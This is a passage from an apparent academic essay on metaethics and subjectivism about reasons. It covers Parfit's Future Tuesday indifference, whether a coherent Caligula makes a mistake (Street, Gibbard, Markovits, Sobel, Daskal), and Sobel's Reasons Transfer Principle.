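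To tell him apart from Indy, Chappell offers each of them a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, a device that can produce any experience from the inside:

- The machine produces intense suffering on Tuesday. Whoever runs it makes sure that the agent doesn't dissociate himself from the pain, for instance by brainwashing him into thinking that it is Wednesday.
- The machine produces moderate suffering on Wednesday.

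The agent chooses in advance, knowing what each session involves. He will have a false belief only later, during the first session, and the people running the machine will have caused it. So the test doesn't break the rule that these agents choose without false beliefs.

The brainwashing is enough to make the calendar man suffer, since his calm depends on knowing the date. It wouldn't work on Indy, who would be calm on a Tuesday whatever day he believed it was. The machine has to override his detachment directly and give him the whole experience of intense suffering.

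| | Does he suffer from the pain if he knows it is Tuesday? | What he picks in Chappell's test |
|---|---|---|
| Man who changes at midnight | Yes, as on any other day | Intense suffering on Tuesday, if he is asked on Sunday |
| Indy | No | Moderate suffering on Wednesday, if what he cares about is how much he suffers |
| Calendar man | Perhaps not | Intense suffering on Tuesday |

Chappell thinks the test poses a dilemma for Street. If Indy picks Wednesday, his choice is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and had simply never suffered on one. If he picks Tuesday, he really is indifferent to it, but he no longer seems reasonable, because he has chosen great suffering over less, and his calm can't excuse the choice when he knows the machine will take it away. Chappell concludes that, either way, genuine Future Tuesday indifference seems as irrational as ever.

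### What Street could say

Street could accept that Indy picks Wednesday and say that this supports her. She claimed that a man who seems mad when described briefly may seem sane when described in detail, and Indy does. When we condemned him, we were imagining ordinary suffering, which he doesn't experience. This is a good reason to be wary of judging agents from brief descriptions, but it doesn't defend Parfit's man, who really does suffer on Tuesdays.

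She could also press the calendar man for details, as she pressed Parfit's. When it is Tuesday morning in Tokyo, it is still Monday afternoon in Honolulu, so he should prefer a pain of 9 in a Tokyo hospital to a pain of 3 in Honolulu at the same moment. An ordeal that runs from eleven on Monday night until one in the morning should bother him only for its first hour. If a guard in the dungeon told him it was Tuesday, he might stop minding his agony, then start again when the guard admitted to misreading the calendar. A commenter on Chappell's post agreed that the calendar man seems irrational, but suspected that the story leaves some variables undefined and that we might not be able to fill them all in, even with careful thought.

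None of these details is a contradiction, though. The calendar man can go by local time wherever his body is, and he can treat a pain that crosses midnight as two pains. People who keep a weekly day of rest have had to settle when the day begins and what to do about the date line, so needing such rules doesn't make an agent impossible. The details do make him look sillier, but a subjectivist can't easily argue from silliness to impossibility. She would have to say that the date is the wrong sort of thing to care about, which her view doesn't let her say about anything.

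Street's remaining option is to agree that the calendar man is possible, that he will suffer, and that he makes no mistake. This fits her theory best and is close to what she says about Caligula. But it makes Indy irrelevant, because Indy was meant to show that we needn't find the verdict absurd once we understand the agent. We understand the calendar man well enough and may still find the verdict about him absurd. Street would have to ask us to believe it because her theory implies it.

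### Whether Caligula must contradict himself

Philosophers agree that a person could enjoy torturing people, but they dispute whether Caligula could value torture, think it through without error, and still value it. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on another of Street's papers, sets out three positions. Humeans such as Street think that an ideally coherent Caligula could exist and would then have reason to torture. Realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, also think he could exist, but they think he would be wrong to act on his values. Kantians say that there could be no such agent.

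The Kantian position is attractive because it promises to reconcile two things that seem to conflict, reasons that depend on the agent's own standpoint and a morality that no agent can escape. Christine Korsgaard's version begins by distinguishing substantive from procedural moral realism, a distinction quoted in *Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Reason*, a University of Edinburgh thesis. Substantive moral realism holds that moral questions have answers because there are moral facts that the questions are about. Procedural moral realism holds only that there are right and wrong ways to answer moral questions. Korsgaard defends the procedural kind, so for her a judgment about what to do is correct when it comes from reasoning well.

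The answer then depends on which rules belong to reasoning well. The thesis mentions two candidates. The hypothetical imperative requires us to take the means to our ends. Caligula can obey it perfectly, for example by buying his instruments in good time. The categorical imperative requires us to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws, and he presumably violates it. A Kantian therefore has to show that the categorical imperative binds everyone who reasons about what to do, including people who feel no inclination to follow it.

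In outline, Korsgaard argues that human beings need reasons because they can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them. They find these reasons in their conceptions of who they are, such as a parent or a citizen. But they need such conceptions only because they are reflective, so anyone who values a particular role is committed to valuing his own humanity, by which she means this reflective nature. She then argues that reasons are public, somewhat as the meanings of words are, so if Caligula's humanity gives him reasons, his victims' humanity gives him reasons too. Caligula seems able to refuse this last step. He can understand that his victims have reasons to want him to stop without taking those reasons as his own.

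David Enoch's "shmagency" objection is a more general objection to deriving norms from agency. Suppose Korsgaard is right that being an agent commits one to morality. Caligula could reply that he is then a shmagent rather than an agent, someone who plans and acts much as agents do but lacks whatever commits them to morality, and he could ask why he should want to be an agent. He would still be possible and still be torturing people, whatever we called him. According to the thesis, Enoch's objection also defeats Street's view because of weaknesses in her account of practical reason. If so, she too has trouble explaining why Caligula should care about coherence.

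### Markovits's argument and Sobel's reply

Julia Markovits argues for a similar conclusion in *Moral Reason* (2014), but she starts closer to subjectivism than Korsgaard does. Sobel divides her argument into four steps:

1. Whatever an agent values after procedurally rational deliberation gives her reasons. He calls this the agent's Fundamental Normative Power.
2. An agent who has this power must be able to explain why she has it.
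3. The subjectivist's explanation, that each person's rational valuing gives reasons to that person and not necessarily to anyone else, is inadequate.
4. The only coherent explanation is that what she rationally values matters because she matters. Other people matter in the same way, so what they rationally value gives her reasons too.

Sobel doesn't discuss Caligula by name, but the argument applies to him. Caligula thinks he has reason to torture because he values it. If he has to explain this by saying that he matters, then his victims matter too, and their wish not to be tortured gives him a reason to stop that he can't coherently ignore.

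Sobel accepts much of this, including the idea that reasons must answer to the agent's point of view. But he doubts that every coherent agent must accept even the first step. If Markovits supports it by appealing to judgments most of us find plausible, a coherent agent who doesn't share those judgments needn't accept it. Sobel reports that Markovits agreed in conversation, but said the later steps rule out the alternatives anyway. He thinks she hasn't done enough to rule out other views on which a person might coherently believe she has reasons.

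On the second step, Markovits imagines an agent who takes it as an unexplained fact that if she rationally values eating pomegranates she has a reason to eat them, and as another unexplained fact that if she values playing Parcheesi she has a reason to play it. Markovits calls this arbitrary and dogmatic and says that it lacks internal coherence. Sobel answers that "incoherent" can mean either inconsistent or not properly orderly. A jumble of unrelated commitments may be a defect, but it isn't contradictory. The agent can also easily make her view more orderly by saying that whatever she favours after rational deliberation gives her reasons. Caligula can say this too, and his outlook is then both consistent and orderly.

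The dispute between Markovits and the subjectivist is mainly about the third step. Markovits says that when we take our ends to matter, we take them to be justifiable in a way that others should be able to recognise. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, she adds that we can offer a principle as a reason only if other people could adopt it. Sobel thinks that subjectivism passes these tests. The claim that each person's rational values give that person reasons is a general theory which applies to everyone, and people who aren't Caligula can understand how it applies to him. (He remarks that subjectivists write papers because they think others can come to see that the view is justified.)

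Markovits suspects that we can recognise a reason as belonging to one person only if we see a related value that belongs to everyone. For instance, we can see that a father has a reason to help his child only if we think there is some value in people helping their children. Sobel separates two claims that this might involve. The first is that if Caligula's values give him a reason, then anyone in the same situation with the same values would have such a reason. The second is that if his values give him a reason, they give everyone a reason. A subjectivist accepts the first claim but denies the second, which is the one Markovits needs. Sobel doesn't try to show that the second claim is false. He objects that Markovits offers it as a suspicion, without an argument, and that people are hardly incoherent for not sharing it.

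Markovits's last argument is about humility. She says that someone who cared only about stamp collecting would be dismissing most other people's sense of what is valuable, with no way to defend doing so. Sobel finds this persuasive against a person who thinks that his valuing something makes it valuable for everyone, but that other people's valuing does not. It doesn't work against a person who thinks that each person's values give that person reasons, since he claims no special authority. So Markovits has a good objection to an arrogant Caligula who thinks that the whole world has reason to help him torture. The Caligula who serves as the counterexample is more modest. He admits that his victims have excellent reason to escape, and he chains them up because he expects them to act on it.

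Markovits might still object that the modest Caligula treats people as if they had no value in themselves. Sobel answers that subjectivists have their own account of how people matter. Even someone who cared about nothing would differ from a rock, because she would have reasons if she started caring about something. Caligula can accept that his victims matter in this way. Accepting it doesn't change what he does to them, and a Kantian will say that this is what is wrong with the subjectivist account. But that is a moral objection to subjectivism, and it doesn't show that Caligula contradicts himself.

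The same argument is meant to cover people who don't care about their own future agony. Markovits says that we have to look out for all sentient beings, including our future selves. On her view the Sunday man wrongs the Tuesday man much as Caligula wrongs his victims, which fits the reading on which he changes at midnight. Sobel objects that her view makes the reason to avoid one's own agony too much like the reason to spare a stranger. Most people think it makes sense to try harder to avoid their own agony than a stranger's. They also think they would have a reason to avoid their own even if no argument for the rationality of morality worked.

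### Which agents survive

The Tuesday case survives in a narrower form. It needs a man who will suffer as much on Tuesday as on any other day, who knows this on Sunday, and who books the 9 because of the date. He can be the man who changes at midnight or the calendar man in the machine. Both are imperfect evidence, because we may disapprove of the first partly for what he does to his Tuesday self, and the second needs a brainwasher. But the simple desire-based theory implies that both men have most reason on Sunday to choose the 9. Indy doesn't test this verdict, since objectivists would approve of his booking too.

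Parfit's agent who is indifferent to all future agony until it starts is easier to accept as possible, because his indifference doesn't depend on a calendar or a machine. Many people are partly like this when they put off seeing a dentist, knowing that the tooth will hurt more later, and it isn't hard to imagine someone who is completely like this.

It is less clear that a coherent Caligula is possible. Sobel concludes that Markovits hasn't shown subjectivism to be incoherent, and so hasn't shown that every possible agent has a reason to be moral. This doesn't prove that a coherent Caligula is possible, and a better Kantian argument might still turn up. According to *Objectivity and Truth*, Street herself stresses that the conditions are demanding, because Caligula's beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony, and probably no actual human being's are. A real torturer is likely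 to have other commitments, such as to his children or his reputation, that count against what he does. But a coherent Caligula could be possible even if no human being is one, and a subjectivist without a Kantian argument has to decide what to say about him.

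## Accepting that a coherent Caligula makes no mistake in reasoning

Allan Gibbard and Sharon Street both accept that if the Kantian arguments fail and a coherent Caligula is possible, his reasoning is faultless and no argument from premises he accepts would have to make him stop. Street concludes that he has conclusive reason to torture. Gibbard thinks someone can reason faultlessly and still be irrational, so he can accept the whole description of Caligula but reject Street's conclusion, which is the verdict people find appalling.

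### How Gibbard can call the anorexic irrational

If rationality were only consistency plus good information, the coherent anorexic in Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) would be rational. Gibbard doesn't have to call her rational, because he thinks such judgments express the speaker's own norms and don't describe anyone's psychology. In his view, someone who calls her starvation irrational expresses norms that forbid it, and she expresses norms that permit it when she calls it rational.

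This is why Gibbard can grant that she is consistent. Everyone in the dispute can accept the psychological claim that her norms permit her to starve without agreeing with her that it is rational to starve. Street cannot grant consistency and withhold agreement in this way, because in her view the anorexic's judgment that she has reason to starve is true if it withstands scrutiny in light of the anorexic's other judgments.

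Gibbard also needs the two speakers to disagree, and they might not if each were only deciding how to live his or her own life. *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (Daskal 2009) explains how Gibbard deals with this in his later book *Thinking How to Live* (2003), where he writes about plans instead of norms. Suppose a man's throat is dry. Jeremy plans to drink if in the man's shoes, and Alice plans not to. If each plan covered only what its owner would do in that situation, they could accept each other's plans without conflict. So Gibbard counts the man's identity as part of his situation. Jeremy and Alice are then both planning for the case of being that man, with his tastes and outlook, and nobody could carry out both plans.

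The speaker plans to eat if he is the anorexic, even with her horror of plumpness. Nobody else will ever be able to use this plan, but it conflicts with hers. A speaker can condemn the other agents in the same way. He plans to stop if he is Caligula, and to book the 3 if he is the Tuesday man on Sunday.

Gibbard gives up the possibility of a proof that would force these agents to change. If "irrational" meant "inconsistent", we could show the anorexic which of her commitments clashed, and she would have to change something. Her commitments don't clash, so we can only tell her about norms she doesn't accept. But only Kantians promised such a proof. Parfit can't argue Caligula out of his values either, and he doesn't think he needs to. He and Gibbard both say that Caligula ought to stop, while admitting that Caligula could hear every argument and carry on.

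### Whom to trust

If an outlook can be consistent and still bad, we need a reason to trust our own judgment over Caligula's. Kurth (2014), in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, sets out Gibbard's answer. People work out how to live partly by listening to each other, so they need a view about who is worth listening to. Some signs of a good judge are what Gibbard calls formal, such as knowing the relevant facts and being dispassionate. Caligula can have all of these, so Gibbard adds that a good judge must also have a statistically normal mental constitution.

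The requirement that a good judge have a normal constitution is strange, because taken literally it would disqualify someone whose compassion is far out of the ordinary. Kurth also notes that Gibbard doesn't settle whether "normal" means the constitution people actually have or whichever one is most common. If it means the most common, then in a world where most people were Caligulas, the Caligulas would be the ones to trust. If it means the one we have, the requirement comes close to defining a good judge as someone like us.

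The more convincing part of Gibbard's answer, which doesn't depend on statistics, is that we usually lose trust in someone when his conclusions clash with those we are most confident of. If we are sure that torture for fun is wrong, a judge's approval of it is evidence against trusting him. We can then give his advice less weight, or take what Gibbard calls a parochial stance and give it none. Gibbard thinks we may have to do this with people whose judgments we find monstrous, "in order to keep our normative moorings."

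Someone who takes the parochial stance can't tell Caligula to his face that he is wrong. That would be pressing him to change his mind with nothing to offer him but the pressure, which Gibbard thinks is browbeating. We can still say among ourselves that he is wrong. This restriction is milder than it sounds, because it limits only what we can decently demand in conversation, and our norms still forbid the torture whether or not Caligula is present.

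Gibbard admits that one can't say which mental constitution is the right one without taking sides on the questions in dispute. Parfit would accept something similar, since he also relies on judgments that he can't prove to a sceptic. Reviewing *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, Gibbard says that the pain of hitting your thumb with a hammer is clearly a reason not to do it. He thinks we have to trust the judgments that stay plausible under severe testing, which is also Parfit's method. But he can't believe that we detect facts outside the natural world by making judgments that pass this test. He has no doubt that things matter, but he is much less certain that Parfit has the right theory of what mattering is. So Gibbard can be an expressivist and give up very few verdicts about Caligula. He does have to explain what he means by saying that Caligula is wrong, if Caligula hasn't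 missed a fact of the kind Parfit believes in.

### Daskal's murderer

Daskal thinks Gibbard can't fully explain it. His argument concerns innocent mistakes, which are actions that we endorse in one way and condemn in another. Most come from false beliefs. For example, someone might plan a holiday on a beach wrecked by a hurricane because the hotel assured her that it had been cleaned up. Her plan makes sense but is still a mistake. Daskal asks whether people who have all the facts can also make innocent mistakes.

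Gibbard thinks a person can plan well and still do the wrong thing. He imagines Socrates in prison, choosing between drinking the hemlock and fleeing Athens. After calm and thorough reflection, Socrates would choose to drink, while his wife Xanthippe, after equally good reflection, would choose to flee. When Xanthippe asks what to do if she is Socrates, she trusts her own ideal judgment and answers that she should flee. When she asks how to plan if she is Socrates, she answers that in his position it would make sense to trust his ideal judgment, and so to plan to drink. She can therefore say that Socrates planned well but did the wrong thing.

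Daskal thinks she is contradicting herself. Planning to do something means treating it as the act worth choosing, so she can't treat drinking the hemlock that way while planning to do something else. Any reasons she has to defer to Socrates about how to plan are also reasons to defer to him about what to do.

Kurth replies that Daskal overlooks the case in which Xanthippe is confident in her own judgment that fleeing is the thing to do. She can still set this conclusion aside and ask what she should do if she came to doubt her ability to judge for Socrates, and her answer may be to do as he would. That is a conditional plan, like planning to go to Las Vegas if one wins the lottery, and it doesn't commit her to drinking the hemlock. Since she isn't in doubt, her direct judgment takes precedence. This seems right, but it makes her endorsement of Socrates's plan fairly weak. It means only that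 she would follow his judgment if she couldn't rely on her own.

Daskal's main objection to Gibbard uses a character much like Caligula. Mortis is a psychopath who prefers to murder people and would still prefer it after ideal reflection. He can't identify any adviser more trustworthy than his own idealised self. Daskal argues that a plan for the case of being Mortis has to rely on what Mortis can recognise. Telling him to do what a decent person would advise is useless because he can't tell who is decent, just as "buy low, sell high" is useless because nobody can tell at the time whether the price is low. Daskal concludes that we must plan for Mortis to follow his idealised self, who recommends murder, so murder is both the thing for Mortis to do and the thing for him to plan to do. But Daskal thinks the murder is also wrong. He calls it an innocent mistake of mental constitution, and claims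 that Gibbard can't express the judgment that it is wrong because his plans already endorse it.

Gibbard might try to express the judgment that the murder is wrong as a plan not to murder if one were in Mortis's position but had one's own constitution. But each speaker would then be planning for a different case. Two people who called the murder wrong wouldn't be agreeing, and someone with Mortis's constitution who called it right wouldn't be disagreeing with either of them. Gibbard made the agent's identity part of the situation to avoid this problem.

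He might instead appeal to plans about what to feel, since he explains moral judgments partly in terms of guilt and resentment. Daskal replies that plans for being Mortis would have to follow Mortis's idealised self about feelings too. He compares three judgments that Gibbard ought to be able to tell apart:

| Judgment | Plan for what to do as Mortis | Plan for what to feel as Mortis |
|---|---|---|
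| Murder is the thing to do, and it isn't wrong | Murder | No guilt |
| Murder is the thing to do, but it is wrong, and he can see that it is | Murder | Guilt |
| Murder is the thing to do, but it is wrong, and he is incapable of seeing that it is | Murder | No guilt |

The top and bottom rows contain the same plans, although the judgments differ. Resentment doesn't distinguish the judgments either, because someone with Mortis's constitution would see nothing to resent in the murder. Daskal concludes that expressivism may explain the vast majority of our judgments about what to do, but that a few aren't tied to any action or feeling.

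Kurth answers that Gibbard can assess planners as well as plans. When we plan for being Mortis, we have to use his preferences, so we conclude that he should murder. When we step back, we remember our confidence that murder is wrong and see that Mortis is a hopeless judge of how to live. We can therefore say that his judgments are mistaken because they come from a deviant constitution. He wouldn't accept this explanation, but he doesn't need to, because our stance towards him is parochial.

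This doesn't quite meet the objection. An unreliable judge can be right by luck, so we can distrust Mortis's judgment without thinking that he is wrong. If we have concluded that murder is the thing for Mortis to do, then he is right to think so, however bad a judge he is in general. Kurth needs our confidence that murder is wrong to apply to Mortis's case, but Daskal asked what that confidence consists in once our plans for that case recommend murder.

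Gibbard would do better to deny that they recommend it. Kurth considers this reply as well. If we ask what we would do if we were Mortis, the answer is probably that we would murder people, but we can predict this without planning or endorsing it. What to do if we are Mortis is a different question, and we can answer that we should kill nobody. Kurth isn't sure the reply works, because Gibbard says very little about how to plan for being someone so monstrous, and Kurth grants Daskal's reading for the sake of argument. But the comparison with "buy low, sell high" doesn't support Daskal here. Mortis can tell whether he is killing someone, so he could follow the instruction "kill nobody", and he lacks only a motive to do it. If the thing to do must always be something that the agent's own motives would lead him to, Bernard Williams was right about reasons, and Gibbard needn't accept that. His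 verdict on the anorexic already goes against it, since he would say that the thing to do, if one is her, is to eat, even though nothing in her outlook recommends eating.

If Gibbard takes this line, he has to give up Daskal's feeling that it is in some sense reasonable for Mortis to murder, which doesn't seem a great loss. He also says that discussing how to live depends on people having sufficiently similar reactions, and that where reactions are too far apart, a question may lose its point as a topic for agreement or disagreement. Kurth thinks that this is all the objectivity an expressivist should want, and that Daskal begs the question by demanding more. But this limit on disagreement fits awkwardly with the case for calling Caligula irrational. If his reactions are so unlike ours that we no longer share a question, it is hard to see how we disagree with him about its answer.

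### What Street accepts

Street's concession follows from her definition of a reason. Caligula judges that the fun of torturing people is a conclusive reason to do it, and because his outlook is coherent, none of his other judgments overturns this one. So on her definition, he has conclusive reason to torture people.

Street's concession extends to reasons that Caligula hasn't noticed, just as the woman bound for Rome has a reason to take the plane. If he can only get a victim by bribing a guard, he has a reason to bribe the guard even before this occurs to him. Street's theory may also imply too few reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives the example of saving a child from drowning at no risk or inconvenience to oneself. On Street's view, it is unclear that someone would have a reason to do this if nothing in her outlook favoured it. Such a person may be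 easier to imagine than a coherent torturer, and many people will find the verdict that she has no reason to save the child almost as bad.

Kurth reports that Street herself sees a problem in having to allow that Caligula "is not making a mistake." He suggests that she could follow Gibbard and say that Caligula's constitution leaves him innocently mistaken about what to do, though he adds that she would need to say more. But Street probably cannot use Gibbard's reply. When Gibbard talks about Caligula's reasons, he expresses his own norms, so he can condemn Caligula's choice while granting that it fits Caligula's outlook. On Street's view, Caligula's outlook determines whether a claim about his reasons is true. To call him mistaken from our standpoint, she would have to change her account of what such claims are, which would bring her close to expressivism.

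The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought consequences like these were enough to refute views such as Street's. *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism* describes him as seeing a choice between objective moral truths and a view that tolerates genocide. According to *Objectivity and Truth*, he would choose the objective truths even if nobody could explain how we come to know them. Street has several replies meant to make her side of the choice look less repugnant.

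### Do her replies make the concession cheaper?

Street's reply that no actual human being is likely to meet the conditions partly answers the fear that her theory implies that real torturers are in the right. When an agent's judgments conflict, Street gives priority to the one that is more deeply the agent's own, which is the one that supports, and is supported by, more of the agent's other judgments about what she has reason to do. In Street's example, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The chilli contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgment about her health is much more deeply hers, so she has conclusive reason not to eat the chilli. Similarly, a real torturer could have conclusive reason to stop if his cruelty conflicts with other commitments that are more deeply his.

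But this assumes that there is a conflict. A man who loves his own children and despises everyone else's may see no conflict between his love and his cruelty, and it isn't obvious that there is one. Street's definition also requires only that a particular judgment withstand scrutiny from the agent's other judgments. A real sadist might be muddled about money, religion and his health without this counting against his judgment that he has reason to hurt people. If so, her concession doesn't require perfect harmony, and it may apply to some actual people. Even if it applies to none, Dworkin's objection remains. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues, about a different kind of case, that even by Street's own standards we shouldn't dismiss an example just because it is merely possible.

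Sharon Street thinks that if we imagined Caligula in vivid detail, it would seem less counterintuitive that he has reason to torture. She did this with Indy, who turned out to feel no distress on Tuesdays. But those details changed how much suffering there was. However strange we make Caligula, his victims suffer as much as before. Details about him can only make it easier to believe that he has no attitude opposed to torture. Perhaps he has never felt pity, and has never thought of other people's approval as worth having. The more such details we add, the more he resembles a clever predator, and we don't usually think that a crocodile is overlooking a reason to let its prey go.

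That comparison makes it easier to accept that Caligula has no reason to stop, but it gives less support to the claim that he has conclusive reason to go on. People who don't think a crocodile has a reason to spare its prey don't usually think it would be making a mistake if it did. Street's theory implies that Caligula would be making a mistake if he let a victim go on a whim, because he would be acting against his own conclusive reasons. Her vivid description may persuade us that reasons don't apply to him, but she needs us to accept that he has conclusive reason to go on.

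Street's next point is that Caligula's reasons needn't be ours. This is true on her theory, and it corrects a common misreading. Someone who hears that Caligula has conclusive reason to torture may wrongly conclude that torture is all right, or that other people ought to respect his decision. If we value people's not suffering, we have reason to hide his victims from him, and the reason he would have to find them carries no weight in our deliberations. But people who found the verdict incredible were thinking about his reasons, and they won't be reassured to hear that we needn't share those reasons.

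Street adds that we can condemn Caligula and would be within our rights to stop him, and Kurth notes that she is willing to call him despicable. Her view therefore doesn't require tolerance or leave us helpless in front of a torturer. But this is a more limited answer to the original complaint, because we can also detest and fight people who are making no mistake, such as a competent enemy general. Most people who condemn Caligula think that the suffering he causes counts against his conduct, and that he is wrong to act as if it didn't. Street can't add this to her condemnation.

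Her remaining reply is that we should separate moral reasons from reasons overall. A reader describes it in a comment on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, which welcomes Street's constructivism. On this reply, when we recoil from the claim that Caligula has reason to torture, we may be hearing it as the claim that he has a moral reason. Once we set this reading aside, we can say that torture is immoral and that Caligula has conclusive reason to do it anyway.

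This is the most useful of Street's replies because it explains part of the intuition instead of only telling us to live with it. Many people do hear "he has every reason to" as a kind of approval. The reply also fits with Parfit, who allowed in 1984 that someone might be deplorable without being irrational. But the commenter asks what sort of truth "torture is immoral" would then be. It could be a truth about value that holds whatever anyone's attitudes are, but Street argues that there are no such truths. It could depend on people's attitudes, but then so would the badness of a coherent Caligula, or of aliens who hunt humans for sport, which the commenter finds implausible. Or it could be true independently of attitudes without being a truth about reasons or value. Morality would then be something like a classification, and Caligula could agree that his conduct was immoral without thinking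 this a reason to change it. The commenter isn't sure that this is a problem, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that, by keeping moral condemnation, Street had kept something that ought to matter to Caligula.

In the same exchange, exapologist proposes a version of constructivism that concedes less. It ties reasons to the basic evaluative judgments of a species, so what follows from human judgments applies to every human being. A human Caligula would then have a reason to stop, and only an alien one would have reason to torture. This verdict is much more comfortable, but the view departs from Street's, which ties an agent's reasons to that agent's own standpoint. Anyone who adopts it has to explain why the attitudes of other humans should bind a man who doesn't share them, and they can't say that he would endorse those attitudes on reflection, because he wouldn't.

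### What Caligula can say about us

Caligula could use Gibbard's and Street's theories too. As an expressivist, he could say that it is irrational not to torture people, and that anyone who feels pity has a deviant constitution and is no judge of how to live. He could also take a parochial stance towards us, refrain from browbeating us, and complain about us to other Caligulas. As a constructivist, he could admit that we have reason to interfere with him, add that our reasons aren't his, and then condemn us and lock us up. So it can seem that Gibbard and Street leave us with nothing to say against Caligula that he can't say against us.

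This damages Gibbard's view less than it seems to. His norms and Caligula's conflict about the same case, so he can't accept both, and accepting his own means thinking that Caligula's are wrong. Caligula could say something similar about Gibbard's norms, but that doesn't show that he would be right. Parfit is in the same position, since a Caligula who believed in objective reasons could claim that the value of torture was self-evident and that the rest of us couldn't see it. On any view that allows coherent people to have terrible values, those people can use the same words as the view's defenders.

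Street uses the same symmetry against realists. In a passage discussed in Chappell's *moral lottery* (2011), Street compares the realist to someone who insists, without independent evidence, that he has won the New York Lottery. There are countless possible creatures with coherent values unlike ours. If there is a truth about value that doesn't depend on any of them, she thinks we should expect to be among those who can't recognise it, along with Caligula and the grass-counter. Chappell answers that in a real lottery we can work out the chance of winning from the number of tickets, but we have no similar basis for giving each possible set of values the same chance of being correct. A person who is confident that torture is bad won't do so. (Street's evolutionary argument is a further reason to doubt that our values are the correct ones.) Caligula could also assign the odds in his own favour,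 so the symmetry returns. But this shows that realists can't settle the matter from a neutral starting point, which most of them never claimed they could do.

The objection affects Street differently, because she accepts what Caligula says about his reasons. She thinks that he has reason to torture and that we have reason to stop him, and he can agree with her on both points. Only their aims conflict, and neither has made an error that the other could point to. She can still prefer our aims, fight for them and teach them to her children. Her view therefore lets condemnation guide what people do about Caligula, but it does not make it true that he is getting something wrong. Gibbard's view goes further towards supporting that claim.

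Most of Street's replies also work only if Caligula has victims. If the agent is instead Parfit's man who doesn't care about his own future agony, there is nobody else to protect and hardly anything to condemn, and only his own reasons are in question. Distinguishing moral reasons from reasons overall doesn't help, because few people think his reason to avoid the agony is a moral one. Street could still say that no actual person is so thoroughly indifferent, or that we haven't imagined him properly. But Parfit already describes him fairly fully, and the agony will hurt him as much as it would hurt anyone.

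## Changing the theory to fit the intuition about agony

Sharon Street and David Sobel both think that reasons come from what agents value, but they disagree about Parfit's man who doesn't mind his future agony. Street thinks he has a reason to avoid it only if something he now cares about depends on avoiding it. Sobel agrees with Parfit that the man has a reason to avoid the agony whatever he now cares about, and argues that a subjectivist can accept this.

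Sobel's subjectivism was unusual because it does not limit the ultimate sources of reasons to present desires. According to Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, most subjectivists before 2011, if not all, accepted that limit, and he lists Williams, Schroeder and Street among them. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, calls theories with this limit presentist and identifies them as the ones that the agony argument threatens.

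### From a dislike to a reason on Sunday

Sobel starts from Parfit's own account of agony, on which people have no reason to dislike the feeling, but their dislike gives them a reason to make it stop. Subjectivists think about reasons in general in much the same way, holding that someone has a reason to avoid a thing because he simply is against it.

Parfit replied that a dislike isn't a desire. Sobel thinks this matters little, because subjectivists and objectivists disagree about whether our reasons come from our being for or against things or from independent standards, and to dislike something is to be against it. He also thinks dislikes probably are a kind of desire. On his view, someone dislikes one sensation more than another if, having had both and remembering them accurately, she would rather have the other because of how it feels. Roger Crisp offered a counterexample, a person who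 has never been in serious pain and briefly wants it for its novelty, without enjoying it. Sobel answers that the novelty attracts this person, not how the pain feels.

Subjectivists also have a special reason to trust dislikes. They discount desires that rest on a mistake, but someone in agony is hardly mistaken about what it is like. An objectivist could try to leave attitudes out by saying that pleasure and pain are just feelings, like pins and needles, which we could recognise whether or not we cared about them. Sobel (2005) argued in *Pain for Objectivists* that it is then hard to see why they would give anyone reasons. If pleasure were only a kind of sensation, someone could feel it without liking it, and would then seem to have no reason to seek it.

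A subjectivist can explain why the Tuesday man has a reason on Tuesday to stop the pain, and Parfit doesn't dispute this. It is harder to explain why he has a reason on Sunday. Sobel grants that someone can know he will be desperate to get out of hell and still not care now. He thinks a vivid and lasting impression of hell would move most real people, but perhaps not every possible agent. He therefore adds a rule to ideal deliberation, which he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle. If a person will later have a reason to get something, such as relief from pain, she has a reason now to make it easier to get later.

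To see what the principle changes, suppose that a pain's score is also the strength of the sufferer's reason to avoid it when it comes, provided that he minds it. The table shows the strength of each man's reasons on Sunday.

| Agent and theory | Against the 9 on Tuesday | Against the 3 on Wednesday | What he has most reason to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday man, present desires only | 0 | 3 | The 9 |
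| Tuesday man, with the principle | 9 | 3 | The 3 |
| Man indifferent to all future pain, present desires only | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Man indifferent to all future pain, with the principle | 9 | 3 | The 3 |
| Indy, with or without the principle | 0 | 3 | The 9 |

Indy, Street's man who stays detached from his pain all through Tuesday, will have no reason then to stop it, so the principle gives him no reason on Sunday to avoid it. He and the Tuesday man may have the same preference on Sunday, but the principle treats them differently because only one of them will suffer.

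The principle also helps a subjectivist answer Parfit's complaint that she can't call the Tuesday man's preference arbitrary. She can say that the man has a reason to care about how much he will mind each ordeal, and that the scores measure this while the day of the week doesn't. Similarly, she can say that the man who remembers being whipped knows how much he would mind it, so he has a reason to want never to go through it again.

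### Whether the result is still subjectivism

Parfit could answer that subjectivists may not appeal to future desires. Sobel suspects that Parfit had Bernard Williams's view in mind. Williams thought that a reason must be able to explain what a person would do after sound deliberation, and a desire the man won't have until Tuesday can't explain what he does on Sunday.

Sobel thinks that subjectivists should drop this requirement anyway. Suppose a woman has a reason to look up some fact. Her fully informed self has no motive to look it up, because she already knows it, and her actual self may have no motive either. Many subjectivists therefore ask what the informed self would want the actual self to do. On that version, a person can have a reason that wouldn't motivate either self.

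Sobel also borrows a point from Christine Korsgaard. Williams required only that reasons move people who deliberate soundly, so we have to settle what sound deliberation involves before we can apply his requirement. If it involves caring now about what one will care about later, anyone who deliberates soundly on Sunday will be moved by Tuesday's agony. Parfit's man, who is meant to be indifferent even after ideal deliberation, is then impossible, because on Sobel's view his indifference shows that he hasn't deliberated ideally.

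Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, thinks that subjectivists who appeal to future desires lose the best arguments for their view. He sets out four of these arguments:

- Reasons must be able to explain what people do.
- Reasons must be able to motivate the people who have them.
- The only clear meaning we can give to "he has a reason to do it" is that he would be motivated to do it if he deliberated well.
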